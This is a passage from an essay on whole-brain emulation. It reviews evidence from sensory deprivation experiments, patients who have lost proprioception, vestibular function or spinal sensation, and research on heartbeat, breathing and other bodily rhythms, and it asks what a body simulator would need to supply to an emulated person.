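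The connected side kept producing waking activity, while large waves slower than two cycles per second appeared over the isolated side. Colombo and colleagues also measured how steeply signal strength falls from slow frequencies to fast ones, a slope that steepens in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The slope in the isolated cortex fell between those recorded in 44 healthy children during the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements). Activity in the diseased cortex had been slightly slow before surgery, but the slope steepened in all ten children afterwards.

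The surgery cut the cortex off from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep it awake, as well as from the senses, so this doesn't prove that cortex without sensation falls asleep. In ordinary sleep, slow waves appear when activating systems in the brainstem reduce the chemical signals they send upwards. Damage to those systems can produce the same waves in someone whose senses are intact. Colombo and colleagues point out that the healthy hemisphere also lost its links to the other side but stayed awake, so the slow waves must result from losing input from deeper in the brain. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a study of patients whose hemispheres had been surgically separated, similarly found that separation alone does not let one half of the brain sleep while the other is awake.

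The earlier experiments help distinguish the effects of lost sensation from those of lost arousal. After one to three days of darkness and silence, volunteers' skin conducted electricity better, a sign of higher arousal, and over a week their alpha rhythm slowed by about one cycle per second. They didn't fall into anything like permanent deep sleep. The volunteers' brainstems were still working, so missing arousal signals are a more likely cause of the children's slow waves than missing sensation. But the two can't be fully separated, because sensory input normally helps drive the arousal system.

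An emulation could therefore end up in something like deep sleep, even with an excellent simulated body, if the brain model left out parts of the brainstem or the slow chemical signals they send. Engineers who saw slow waves in an emulation that was meant to be awake should check the arousal system before improving the simulated environment. It is uncertain whether anyone would be suffering in the meantime. Colombo and colleagues think the pattern fits absent or reduced awareness, but they caution against inferring unconsciousness from slow waves alone.

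### Weeks and months alone

Most sensory deprivation experiments also isolated people and confined them to a small space. In 1969 Zubek, Bayer and Shephard tried to separate the effects of these three conditions. One group spent a week in a room with pictures, books, radio, television and visitors. A second group had the same room but no visitors, and had recorded music and a viewer with hundreds of slides instead of radio and television. The researchers compared both groups with people kept in featureless light and noise, and attributed the loss of thinking ability almost entirely to the sensory restriction. Confinement produced about half of the slowing in the alpha rhythm, and isolation added nothing to it.

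Even confined people who had television and visitors reported restlessness, worry, muddled thinking, changes in how they saw themselves and experiences resembling hallucinations. Isolation, and especially sensory restriction, made these more frequent. *Responses to confinement* (Zuckerman, Persky and colleagues, 1968) also found that eight hours of confinement was stressful even when people had company and normal sensation. Harper concluded that social isolation was "relatively unimportant" for the classic effects.

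That conclusion applies to volunteers who would see their friends again within a week. Longer Soviet experiments, which Zubek also reviewed, suggest otherwise. When Gorbov and colleagues shut people alone in a pressure chamber for 15 days, breakdown products of adrenal hormones rose in those who had no contact with anyone but not in those who could communicate with the experimenters. In another study, three people spent 60 days in social isolation. From about the twentieth day, their breathing slowed, their blood pressure fell, their heart rate rose and their coordination got worse. Three people are too few to establish much, but a one-week experiment would have missed these changes.

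Deprivation outside the laboratory lasts longer, but its effects are harder to interpret. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a review published in 2026, links a few days or weeks of reduced stimulation or company to depressive symptoms and loss of motivation, particularly in prisoners, hospital patients and polar researchers. A prisoner in solitary confinement loses company, variety, freedom of movement and control over the date of release at once, so the effects of each loss are hard to separate. Antarctic winter crews have company and useful work, yet some members also become low and listless, which suggests that company isn't enough to protect everyone. Crews on simulated space missions also have colleagues and tasks but little variety. Because the members of both kinds of crew have company, studying them can't show how much worse they would be alone.

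Some evidence suggests that routine helps. In Soviet isolation studies lasting up to 60 days, special exercises and a planned cycle of work reduced disturbances in sleep, heart function, brain activity and the capacity to work. An emulated person in a dull environment could easily be given both, along with conversation, which doesn't need a lifelike room. The hormone results are a reason to provide conversation from the first day.

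### Leaving an emulated person with little input

Volunteers in these experiments could leave, and about a third of those in North America did so before the planned end, whether the experiment was to last two days or fourteen and whether they were in darkness or blank light. Zubek and Schutte measured stress hormones in 31 men facing a week of blank light and noise. The 18 who finished had no more adrenaline in their urine than a comparison group, but it had risen sharply in those who left after the second day. Published findings on long deprivation therefore come mostly from people who could tolerate it. An emulated person who could not stop the simulation might be in the position of a man who wanted to leave but was kept inside for the rest of the week.

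A pause button would help, and it would work unusually well in an emulation because a person whose brain model has stopped experiences nothing while engineers fix the fault. The emulated person would need to be able to press it themselves. They should probably also have a clock, because an Australian researcher, Francis, found that volunteers endured immersion in water better when he told them how much time had passed.

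Duration has to be measured in the emulated person's own time. If an emulation ran at 100 times the speed of a living brain and its operators left it in an empty room over a two-day weekend, the person would spend 200 days there. That is more than 14 times the longest stay in Zubek's dome. No controlled experiment offers guidance on such a period, and the Soviet results give reason not to extrapolate from a good first week.

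Expectation would make an emulated person's symptoms harder to diagnose. The first emulated people would have signed extraordinary consent forms and would wake up knowing that their sanity was in question. Like the panic button, but more strongly, this could produce symptoms by suggestion. If one of them reported that the walls seemed unreal, the cause might be the graphics, the brain model or apprehension. Researchers could compare copies given different briefings in identical rooms, but this would mean deliberately frightening some of them.

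Even in the strictest experiments, people still felt the mattress, heard their own breathing and heartbeat, and ate. A living retina also keeps sending impulses to the brain in darkness. A simulated sense that supplied no signal would be more like a severed nerve than a dark room, and Zubek's group didn't test that condition. If the emulation's visual system wasn't ready, random noise would be a poor substitute, because people fared much worse under blank light and a constant hum than in darkness and silence. The safest stopgap would be to reproduce the resting signals of a healthy eye in the dark, and to get the limbs working before the visual environment was finished.

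## What happens to people who lose the sense of their own body?

Volunteers in the deprivation experiments could always feel the mattress under them. A few people have lost touch and proprioception from most of the body because disease destroyed the nerve fibres that carry these senses, and some have lived this way for decades. Others have lost the vestibular sense, or all feeling below a spinal injury. The experiences of all these people are the best available guide to how an emulated person would fare if the body simulator left out a sense or got it wrong.

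### Ian Waterman and GL

Ian Waterman, whom scientific papers call IW, lost touch and proprioception below the collar at 19, after a viral infection. A woman known as GL lost them at 31, from the mouth down. In both cases the illness destroyed the thick nerve fibres that carry touch, pressure and proprioception but spared the thinner ones for pain and temperature. According to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, their motor nerves and vestibular sense also survived. Waterman still has normal sensation from his neck muscles, but GL has none from hers.

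Although his motor nerves were intact, Waterman couldn't at first make any controlled movement. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* describes how he compensates by watching his limbs, or picturing where they should be, and planning each action before he makes it. Even sitting takes thought. He reports that he has to go to bed when he has a head cold, because he can't think clearly enough to move.

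*Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception* (Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues, 2021) reports that Waterman began relearning intensively within months of his illness, and that he cooks and dresses himself. He grips things mainly with his thumb and first two fingers and often keeps the other two out of the way. GL never walked unaided again, and gave up trying because it demanded so much of her. This may be partly because she lacks the signals from the neck that normally relate the position of the head, with its eyes and inner ears, to the rest of the body. But the two patients differ in many other ways, so this is a guess. By ages 65 and 70, both used wheelchairs, and *Somatosensory Loss Influences the Adoption of Self-Centered Versus Decentered Perspectives* describes them as severely impaired when they can't see.

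Waterman's relearning seems to have changed how he represents his body. In *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery*, ter Horst, Cole and colleagues (2012) gave him a task that people can solve by imagining either a movement or a picture. He was worse than other people at imagining the movement and better at imagining the picture. Miall and colleagues hid his hands and asked him to direct a cursor to where he judged his knuckles and fingertips to be. Healthy people greatly underestimate the length of their fingers in this test. Waterman was more accurate, perhaps because he had learned the shape of his hands from sight and daily use, without the distortions that touch normally introduces.

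Waterman seems to have lost a more automatic kind of body knowledge. People usually react faster to a light that appears near their own visible hand, even when the hand has nothing to do with the task. He did not react faster. Miall and colleagues conclude that he now needs conscious effort to know where his body is.

Even so, in *Losing Touch*, a book by the clinical neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole, Waterman describes himself as "completely, totally, embodied", and says that otherwise he wouldn't know where he was. He still feels that his body is his own, but when he wakes each morning he has to open his eyes and work out where it is. Waterman adapted unusually well, and patients who coped badly may be less willing to spend decades in laboratories. These experiments also tested perception and movement, so they are weak evidence about mood.

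### Growing up without touch

Miall and colleagues compared Waterman with KS, a 40-year-old woman who has had no bodily sensation since birth. She lacks the thin nerve fibres as well as the thick ones. KS has college and law degrees, uses a wheelchair, and has always said that she has a sense of her body. She says she still feels present when she closes her eyes and the world goes away.

Unlike Waterman, KS reacted faster to lights near her hand, provided she could see the hand. Her reactions were also faster overall, at 360 milliseconds compared with 479 for people her age. Miall and colleagues suggest that sight partly replaced proprioception while her brain was developing, so that she tracks her body without thinking about it. Waterman's brain had matured with normal sensation, and he had to rely on deliberate strategies.

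The loss affected KS in other ways. She doesn't cut up food, button clothes or brush her teeth, and can't move her last three fingers independently. Before the cursor test she needed a short lesson in the names of her fingers. Early adaptation seems to have given her a secure sense of having a body but not much skill in using it. She is only one person, though, and abnormal joints and muscles in her hands account for some of the difficulty.

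A larger group of people lack working PIEZO2, a protein that turns mechanical force into electrical signals in the nerve endings for touch and proprioception. *Innocuous pressure sensation requires A-type afferents but not functional PIEZO2 channels* describes tests on seven of them. They couldn't tell one point on the skin from two, even when the points were 20 millimetres apart, but they judged the pressure of a cuff squeezing their leg as well as anyone else. People like Waterman can't feel gentle pressure at all, so they can't use it to tell that they are sitting or leaning, as people without PIEZO2 can.

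Even so, a lifetime of practice doesn't make up for what they are missing. *Genetic exploration of roles of acid‐sensing ion channel subtypes in neurosensory mechanotransduction* reports that their movements are unsteady and miss their targets, and *Piezo2 in Mechanosensory Biology* counts poor proprioception among the most serious effects of the condition. *Expanding the Clinical Spectrum of PIEZO2 Duplications* also lists curved spines, fixed joints, wasted muscles and breathing trouble at birth. An emulated person could avoid these physical problems, because software can keep a simulated spine straight whatever signals the mind receives from it. PIEZO2 also contributes to interoception, so it is harder to attribute any one problem to the loss of proprioception.

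An emulated adult would start out much more like Waterman than like KS, because their brain would have relied on bodily signals for decades and would not have organised itself around sight in childhood.

### Losing the inner ear

The vestibular sense can be weakened or lost, or it can produce false signals. In bilateral vestibular loss, both inner ears respond weakly to movement or not at all. Ménière's disease and vestibular migraine cause attacks in which the room seems to spin.

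People who have lost inner-ear balance function on both sides are unsteady and often fall, especially in the dark or on rough ground. *Spatial Orientation Impairment in Patients With Bilateral Vestibulopathy and Persistent Postural–Perceptual Dizziness* (Oertle, Becker‐Bense and colleagues, 2025) associates their imbalance with spatial disorientation. The loss may also affect thinking not obviously connected with balance. In a Munich thesis, Popp found that these patients did worse than healthy people of their age on tests of spatial ability, short-term memory, processing speed and executive function (planning and controlling one's thinking). Patients who had lost the function of one inner ear had trouble only with spatial tasks and processing speed. These results don't prove that the missing signals caused the deficits, but they give anyone who wants emulations for intellectual work a reason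 to simulate the inner ear accurately.

The effects on mood are surprisingly mild. Decker, Limburg and colleagues surveyed 7,083 outpatients at a dizziness clinic for *Intact vestibular function is relevant for anxiety related to vertigo* (2019), and had full data for 3,830 with common diagnoses. Anxiety about vertigo was low in people with vestibular loss and highest in those with Ménière's disease, vestibular migraine or functional dizziness, a condition in which the inner ear works normally. The groups didn't differ on questionnaires about general anxiety.

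*'Excess anxiety' and 'less anxiety'* (Brandt and Dieterich, 2020) reports that in one study 24% of people with bilateral loss had a psychiatric disorder, close to the roughly 20% in the general population, compared with 49% of people with vestibular migraine. It also reports that about 28% of people with bilateral loss were afraid of heights, the same as in the general population, compared with 61% of people with vestibular migraine. People with bilateral loss fall often but rarely complain of being afraid to fall. Brandt and Dieterich suspect that anxiety about vertigo depends on a working inner ear. A simpler explanation is that a stable loss is predictable, whereas people with Ménière's disease never know when the next attack will come.

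People with low anxiety can still have a poor quality of life. In *Body-maps of emotions in bilateral vestibulopathy*, Nakul, Dabard and colleagues (2020) note that people with vestibular loss in both ears report a poorer quality of life than healthy people, both physically and socially.

### Unreality and leaving the body

Dizzy patients often say they feel detached from themselves or that their surroundings seem unreal. Yen Pik Sang and colleagues (2006), in *Depersonalisation/derealisation symptoms in vestibular disease*, gave 50 patients and 50 healthy people of similar age a list of 28 such experiences. The patients had them more often and more severely, and their answers distinguished them from the healthy group in 92% of cases.

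That figure probably exaggerates how detached the patients felt, because one of their most common symptoms, a feeling of walking on shifting ground, could also describe poor balance. In a more persuasive second experiment, researchers ran water into the ears of 20 patients and 20 healthy people, which stimulates the inner ear as though the head were turning. The healthy people reported feelings of unreality that they said they had never had before, and the patients reported feelings of unreality that they recognised from their illness.

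Some patients also feel that they have left their body. Lopez and Elziere (2018), in *Out-of-body experience in vestibular disorders*, compared 210 people with dizziness with 210 others matched for age and sex. They found that 14% of the dizzy group had had an out-of-body experience, compared with 5% of the other group, and most of the patients who had one did so only after their dizziness began. Live Science's *What Causes Spooky Out-of-Body Experiences?* describes a man who felt, while driving, that he was outside his car looking in at himself. The experiences were more common in patients who were anxious, depressed or already prone to depersonalization, so a faulty inner ear is unlikely to be the whole cause.

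Such episodes can track the vertigo closely. *A neuroscientific account of how vestibular disorders impair bodily self-consciousness* describes an older case in which a man felt himself divide into two people, one who hadn't moved and one who stood to his right. The two then merged, and the vertigo stopped.

### After a spinal injury

A severed spinal cord removes sensation and movement below the injury but leaves the brain intact. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (2012), Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues gave a standard depersonalization questionnaire to 30 patients with spinal cord injuries, half of them incomplete, and 16 healthy people. The patients averaged 41.1 and the healthy people 22.8, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). The patients' average was well below 70, the score at or above which the questionnaire suggests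 a clinical disorder.

Only three of the 28 questions clearly separated the groups. Patients were more likely to say that parts of their body didn't seem to belong to them, that they had to touch themselves to be sure they existed, and that eating felt automatic because they had lost sensations such as hunger. Someone who can't feel their legs or stomach may be accurately describing their injury when they say that a body part doesn't seem to be theirs or that eating feels automatic. The injury less easily explains why they would need to touch themselves to be sure they exist. Patients with injuries higher up the spine were somewhat more likely to say that parts of their body didn't seem to be theirs, though their total scores weren't significantly higher.

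Many people with spinal injuries also have phantom sensations and distortions in the parts they can no longer feel. According to *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us*, some feel that a limb isn't theirs, or that it is a thing or even another person. Unlike patients with certain kinds of brain damage, who believe such ideas, people with spinal injuries know that the feelings are irrational but can't make them stop. An emulated person with an intact brain model might likewise be able to report the problem clearly but unable to stop it.

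The ability to feel that a new body part is one's own seems to survive. Lenggenhager and colleagues used the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a visible fake hand in time with the person's hidden real hand, and many people come to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Patients who could feel touch on at least one finger felt the illusion as strongly as healthy people. Scandola, Tidoni and colleagues (2014), in *Rubber hand illusion induced by touching the face*, found that stroking the face could also produce the illusion in people with tetraplegia, whose injuries affect the arms as well as the legs. They take this as a sign that the brain had reorganised itself after losing signals from the hand. Such flexibility would help an emulated person adjust to a new body, but it also means that prolonged loss of one signal can change how the remaining ones feel.

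### Wrong signals and missing signals

Yen Pik Sang and colleagues suggested that the world seems unreal to vestibular patients because distorted signals from the inner ear contradict their other senses. Deroualle, Toupet and colleagues (2017) extend this idea in *Anchoring the Self to the Body in Bilateral Vestibular Failure*, proposing that a missing vestibular signal does little harm to the sense of self because it doesn't contradict anything. If this is true and holds for other senses, engineers who couldn't repair a faulty sense in a simulated body would do better to switch it off.

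Deroualle and colleagues tested 23 people with severe bilateral vestibular loss and 23 healthy people. Participants counted balls on the walls of a virtual room that contained an avatar. They answered more slowly when the avatar would have seen a different number of balls than they did, a sign that they had partly adopted its point of view. The avatar slowed both groups equally, though it should have slowed the patients more if vestibular signals tie people to their own viewpoint. In another test, an experimenter traced letters such as "p" and "q" on participants' foreheads. A "p" traced there becomes a "q" if the person reads it from inside their own head, and the patients read the letters this way about as often as the healthy participants. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked how close their self felt to their body.

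These results fit the hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 22 patients and 22 healthy people were compared on the question about closeness, and by the paper's calculation, reliably detecting even a large difference would have taken 27 in each group. Some of the patients also had a little vestibular function left, which may have been enough.

Other evidence supports this. In the Munich figures, anxiety is lowest among patients whose inner ears send no signals and high among those whose inner ears send faulty ones. *Anxiety Changes Depersonalization and Derealization Symptoms in Vestibular Patients* reports that when one inner ear suddenly fails, leaving the two sides sending unequal signals, patients have symptoms of unreality that decline over the following months. Zubek's deprivation experiments offer a rough parallel in vision, since unpatterned light did more harm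 than darkness.

Several findings are awkward for the hypothesis:

- It predicts that people who have lost both inner ears should feel less detached than people who have lost one. According to *Personality changes in patients with vestibular dysfunction*, Kathrine Jáuregui-Renaud's group in Mexico found the worst depersonalization scores in patients with bilateral loss.
- *How vestibular dysfunction transforms into symptoms of depersonalization and derealization?* (2023) also found raised depersonalization and panic in people with bilateral loss from inner-ear disease. People whose loss came from an inherited brain disease had neither, although they were just as much at risk of conflicting signals. Their gravity sensors still worked, which suggests that the absence of that signal may do damage in itself.
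- Dary, Kobliska and colleagues, in *Illusory self-location in virtual reality*, gave 34 patients an illusion that shifts where people feel they are. Patients as a whole responded normally, but those with total loss drifted further.
- Wu, Nakul and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-body illusion induced by visual-vestibular stimulation*, produced sensations of floating out of the body in healthy people. The sensations were stronger when the vestibular signal agreed with what the person saw.

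Experiments on amputees have had conflicting results. In *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests*, about 30 people with phantom limb pain had their inner ears stimulated with water. The share who felt detached from their surroundings fell from 44% to 16%. The false signal apparently made them feel better, perhaps by easing their pain. But *Vestibular Versus Cochlear Stimulation on the Relief of Phantom Pain* reports that similar stimulation raised depersonalization scores in 125 people who had lost fingers.

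A missing signal can itself create conflicts. Without vestibular reflexes to steady the eyes, for instance, the world appears to bounce whenever the head moves. Lenggenhager and colleagues reason similarly about spinal injury, after which the brain's established model of the body no longer matches the signals it receives from the body. A defender of the hypothesis can answer much of the above this way, but if every absence counts as a conflict, no result could count against the hypothesis.

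The hypothesis would be testable if "conflict" meant only that one sense's signal disagrees with the others. Researchers could then compare people who lost all vestibular function years ago with people who have frequent attacks of vertigo, using questions about detachment that leave out balance and dizziness. If the first group felt at least as detached as the second, and anxiety didn't explain it, the hypothesis would be wrong. Until someone does this, the case that a faulty signal is worse than no signal is fairly good for anxiety but unproven for the sense of self.

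### What a body simulator could leave out

People have managed without several of the senses that a body simulator would have to supply, but never without all of them.

| What was missing | What still worked | Time since the loss, when tested | Lasting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch and proprioception, lost in adulthood | Sight, hearing, balance, pain and temperature | 39 to 47 years for GL and Waterman | Constant attention to movement |
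| All bodily sensation, from birth | Sight and hearing | 40 years for KS | Very limited use of the hands |
| Most vestibular function | Sight, touch and proprioception | 14 years on average | Falls, disorientation, poorer memory |
| Feeling and movement below a spinal injury | Sight, balance and feeling above the injury | 45 days to 18 years | Parts of the body may feel foreign |

Sight appears in every row. Waterman and KS know where their limbs are almost entirely by looking. If engineers had to start an emulation with poor proprioception, they should at least let the person see their own body accurately and without delay, even if the room around it were bare.

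*Anxiety and physical impairment in patients with central vestibular disorders* gives a hint of what happens when a second sense also weakens. Among people with bilateral vestibular loss, those who also had nerve damage in their limbs were more anxious about their vertigo. The table therefore doesn't show that everything it lists could be left out at once.

Software could spare an emulated person some of the effort that Waterman has to make. A body simulator could hold the body upright in a chair, so that the person wouldn't fall over when distracted. That would free attention for work, though it wouldn't restore any feeling. There is less reason to leave out the sense of balance, because it needs so little computing. The hard part would be keeping the vestibular signal synchronized with what the person sees and feels, since an inner ear that worked only intermittently might be worse than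 none.

Waterman recovered mainly because his brain could learn. The human-scale brain models for which Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the requirements leave out lasting changes in synapses. If a person emulated with such a model had a simulated body that returned no touch or proprioception, they might remain as Waterman was when he first fell ill, unable to control their movements at all.

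## Does the mind need a heartbeat, breath and hunger?

An emulated person would have no heartbeat, breathing or digestion unless the body simulator modelled them. In a living person, signals from inside the body reach the brain by three routes. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem. Other nerves carry signals from the organs, skin and muscles through the spinal cord. The blood carries hormones, glucose and dissolved gases, which act on brain cells directly. Nobody could lose all three routes and live, so the evidence on whether the mind needs these signals comes from people who have lost one route or part of one.

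### Why some theories tie feeling to the body

In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that consciousness arises from feelings such as hunger and pain, which reflect how well the body is keeping itself alive. He thinks the brainstem is essential because it gathers the signals behind these feelings. His main evidence is that every patient his group studied who had completely lost consciousness had brainstem damage. But as with the children whose cortex surgeons had disconnected, the cause could have been a loss of arousal rather than of bodily signals.

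The neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects those predictions when they are wrong. As Young, Ericson and Schooler explain in *I sync, therefore I am* (2026), he treats an emotion as the brain's inference about what is causing a change in the body. Someone whose heart is pounding might feel fear on a cliff but excitement at a concert. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives prediction even more weight. In *Pure Autonomic Failure*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she says she thinks people can still have feelings based mainly on the brain's predictions when no signals come back from the organs to correct them.

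All three theories concern living bodies, so applying them to an emulation takes some extrapolation. If the body simulator sent no internal signals, Damasio's theory implies that the emulated person would lack feelings, and perhaps any sense that their thoughts were their own. Seth's implies muted or confused emotions, at least until the brain stopped expecting a heartbeat. Barrett's implies nearly normal feelings, though these might gradually stop matching what the simulated body was doing.

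The simulator could instead send a steady heartbeat that never responded to anything. On Seth's account, the person might feel fine at rest, but in a crisis their brain would signal for a faster heartbeat and still sense a slow one, so their fear might be weak or strange. On Barrett's account, this could be worse than no heartbeat signal, because the brain would keep revising accurate predictions to match a wrong signal. Damasio's account is harder to apply. A steady signal might be enough if the brainstem only needs plausible input, but no recording would be enough if feeling depends on a body that can really thrive or fail.

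### Fear after a spinal injury

If fear depends on signals from the body, people with spinal injuries should feel less of it, and those injured higher up should lose more. Hohmann interviewed 25 men for *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966). They had been injured at different heights, a median of 11 years earlier. All ten men injured in the neck or upper chest said they felt less fear than before, and seven said much less. One man had dropped a cigarette in bed where he could barely reach it, and he knew he could have burned to death, but he wasn't frightened. Another said of a hard exam, "I don't really feel afraid, not all tense and shaky". Sexual excitement had declined in 24 of the 25.

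Sentimentality, however, increased, with twenty-three of the men crying or getting a lump in the throat more easily than before. That could still fit the theory, because the nerves of the eyes and throat bypass the injured spinal cord.

Hohmann was paraplegic and expected to find a loss of emotional feeling before he began. Some of the same men had told an earlier interviewer that little had changed. They said they trusted Hohmann because he was one of them. They may have been franker with him, or they may have told him what he already believed.

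Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (*Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, 1991) tried to remove this problem. They trained interviewers to treat both sides of the debate as equally valid, and scored the bodily signs of an emotion, such as shaky hands, separately from mental ones, such as a sense of having no control. Of their 37 patients, 23 could recall comparable frights from before and after the injury. Their average score for mental fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, a little under half a standard deviation, while their score for bodily fear stayed at 7.6. Patients with injuries higher on the spine had fewer bodily signs of fear, as expected, but no less mental fear. Anger didn't change significantly. All the patients also rated the changes in their emotions directly, and the averages indicated stronger emotion on 18 of 20 scales.

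The second study is the better one, but it also relied on people's memories of how they felt years before. People may have more to fear after a spinal injury, which could hide some loss of emotional feeling. Still, Bermond and colleagues show that the bodily and mental parts of fear don't always change together.

Losing bodily signals may also make it harder for people to judge their own emotions. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes a study by Pistoia and colleagues in which people with complete spinal cord injuries recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes. An emulated person with the same problem could seem perceptive about other people while misreading their own state.

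None of this seems to make life miserable. NEJM Clinician summarises a study that compared 30 men with spinal injuries to 11 men without disabilities. The injured men rated their quality of life as better than normal, but they had lived with their injuries for many years, so their ratings may not reflect life in the first months after injury.

People with spinal cord injuries also keep much of their internal sensation. The vagus nerve bypasses the cord, and *Visuo-motor and interoceptive influences on peripersonal space representation following spinal cord injury* notes that paraplegia spares the parasympathetic system, the autonomic branch that slows the heart and runs digestion. According to *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, injuries at or above the sixth thoracic segment do disrupt the sympathetic system, which prepares the body for action. Even then,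 the blood carries hormones to the brain.

### A heart that doesn't respond

Pure autonomic failure is a closer match for the steady, unresponsive heartbeat. In this disease, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate, starting in middle age. The heart still beats because it generates its own rhythm, but it doesn't speed up as much as it should during exercise or mental effort.

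*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback (2004)* compared people with this disease to healthy people. The patients did just as well at recognising emotional faces, working out what other people were thinking and playing the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from wins and losses which decks of cards to avoid. The gambling result matters because Damasio and others have proposed that signals from the body steer such decisions, often without people noticing. The patients did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, and this finding needs confirmation, according to the paper.

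The brain-scanning study *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states (2001)* found unusual activity in the patients' brainstems whatever they were doing, and in parts of the cortex in some situations. Barrett takes the scans as a sign that the brain keeps making predictions about the body. She describes the patients' moods and feelings as normal, or impaired so slightly that it is hard to tell.

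These results favour Barrett's account over the stronger claims that the mind needs live bodily signals. They don't refute Damasio, since the patients still breathe, digest and have a pulse, and the 2004 paper suggests that a lifetime of earlier responses may have protected them. An emulated adult would have the same protection, but an emulated infant would not.

The loss of vagal signals is harder to test, because the vagus nerve also helps control the heart, voice and swallowing, and cutting it on both sides of the neck would endanger life. A heart transplant does sever the nerve's branches to the heart, and McKenzie's observation that recipients keep their memories and character suggests that identity doesn't depend on those branches. But the new heart still sends a pulse through arteries that have their own pressure sensors, so transplants are weak evidence of what would happen if the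 brain received no heartbeat signals at all.

Erratic bodily signals look more dangerous than unresponsive ones. In *Emotional orienting during interoceptive threat in orthostatic intolerance*, Owens, Low and colleagues studied people whose hearts race when they stand up or who are prone to fainting. They suggest that people may become anxious when their bodily signals differ from what they expect. Breathing signals are a particular risk because some people with panic attacks are unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide and fear suffocation. A body simulator that set the carbon dioxide level slightly too high could frighten them badly, even in pleasant virtual surroundings.

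### Experiments with false and visible heartbeats

Researchers can also change what people believe about their heart without acting on the heart directly. In one experiment that Young and colleagues review, participants received false feedback that their heart was speeding up. In those with high social anxiety, the brain's electrical response to each real heartbeat grew larger, and this seemed to depend on their worry that other people would notice. The feedback affected them through what they took it to mean, so an emulated person who saw a faulty readout of their simulated pulse might become anxious in the same way.

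Other experiments make the heartbeat visible. Suzuki and colleagues (2013) used a virtual hand that pulsed in time with the participant's heart, and Aspell and colleagues (2013) did something similar with a whole virtual body. Young and colleagues report that the matching pulse strengthened the illusion of owning the hand or body. Later researchers got similar results with a face, and others used images that followed people's breathing to alter their sense of owning a body and of where they were. Because these studies varied the original experiments instead of repeating them exactly, they support the general idea better than they establish the size of the effect.

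The participants' own hearts beat normally in all these studies, so the results can't show that someone without a heartbeat would stop feeling that their body was theirs. They do suggest that the brain compares what it sees with what it senses inside the body, which gives engineers a reason to drive any visible pulse or chest movement from the same model that supplies the internal signals.

### Bodily rhythms and the brain in a vat

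Internal rhythms may do more than inform the brain about the body. They may also help to time its activity. Young and colleagues describe evidence for this from three organs:

- **Heart.** People respond less strongly to most sights, sounds, touches and pains that arrive while the heart is contracting. Emotional images have the opposite effect and seem more intense.
- **Lungs.** People remember and tell fearful expressions apart better while breathing in through the nose.
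- **Stomach.** The stomach produces a slow electrical wave about every 20 seconds, and the strength of the brain's alpha rhythm rises and falls with it.

LNC2's *Cardiac, respiratory, and gastric rhythms independently modulate motor corticospinal excitability in humans* (2025) reports that the rhythms of the heart, breathing and stomach each also affect how readily the brain can drive the muscles. The evidence for breathing is especially broad. *Breathing‐evoked potentials in humans during wakefulness and sleep* analysed recordings from 729 people and found that quiet breathing produced a repeatable series of brain responses, which persisted in simpler form during sleep.

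Young and colleagues conclude that there is a "categorical difference" between a brain in a body and a brain in a vat, the philosophers' image of a brain kept alive in a tank. The university publicised this conclusion in *How the heart, lungs and brain work together to shape experience* (Herrick, 2026), which quotes Young as saying that a brain in a vat would be "cut off from the recurring bodily signals" that anchor experience to a living self.

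Downes (2026) replied in *How your brain and body work together to shape experience* that this misdescribes the thought experiment. The brain in the vat is supposed to receive exactly the signals a body would send, including bodily sensations. He argues that if those signals are physical, engineers can emulate them.

Downes is right about the thought experiment, and his larger point now has some direct support. University of Iowa's *Findings have implications for sleep-related sudden death disorders* (2026) describes recordings from more than 1,200 sites inside the brains of epilepsy patients. Activity across much of the brain followed the patients' breathing, even when a mechanical ventilator set the rhythm. During slow, deep ventilation, it did so in even more of the forebrain. The study shows that the rhythm can come from a machine, but the patients still had real lungs, so whether software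 could replace those remains untested here.

The reply leaves engineers with many signals to supply. *Breathing mode selectively modulates brain-wide functional connectivity* suggests that the rhythm of breathing reaches the brain partly through air moving past receptors in the nose, and partly as a copy of the brainstem's own command to breathe. A good brain model would generate the copy itself, but the body simulator would have to supply the airflow, so there is reason to model the nose even if the virtual world has no smells. People who can't smell have higher rates of depression, and Young and colleagues think the lost rhythm may contribute, though the loss of pleasure in food, of company and of familiar scents could also explain it.

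A looped recording of a heartbeat would also be subtly wrong, because a healthy heart speeds up slightly with each breath in and slows down with each breath out. People whose heart rate varies less tend to have more anxiety and depression, though nobody has shown that the steadier heart rate causes either. Linking the model heart to the model lungs would take very little computing, so there is no good reason to leave the link out.

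It is much less clear how strongly these rhythms should influence the brain. Young and colleagues propose a healthy middle range, in which too much influence causes anxious attention to the body and too little causes numbness and detachment. The data don't fit this pattern neatly. Depressed people show weaker brain responses to their heartbeat, but one of the heart's slower rhythms is more strongly coupled to activity in part of their brain. Unless researchers specify the healthy range for each rhythm in advance, they can make almost any result fit the proposal afterwards. The studies of patients are also mostly correlational, so a disturbed rhythm could be a symptom of distress rather than its cause.

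### Hormones, sleep, hunger and pain

Blood chemistry changes more slowly than a heartbeat, and its effects on motivation are easier to see. The roadmap predicted that the body's chemicals would be fairly easy to simulate. Anders Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation could probably leave out much of the biochemistry, but that "the headache is figuring out what affects their production."

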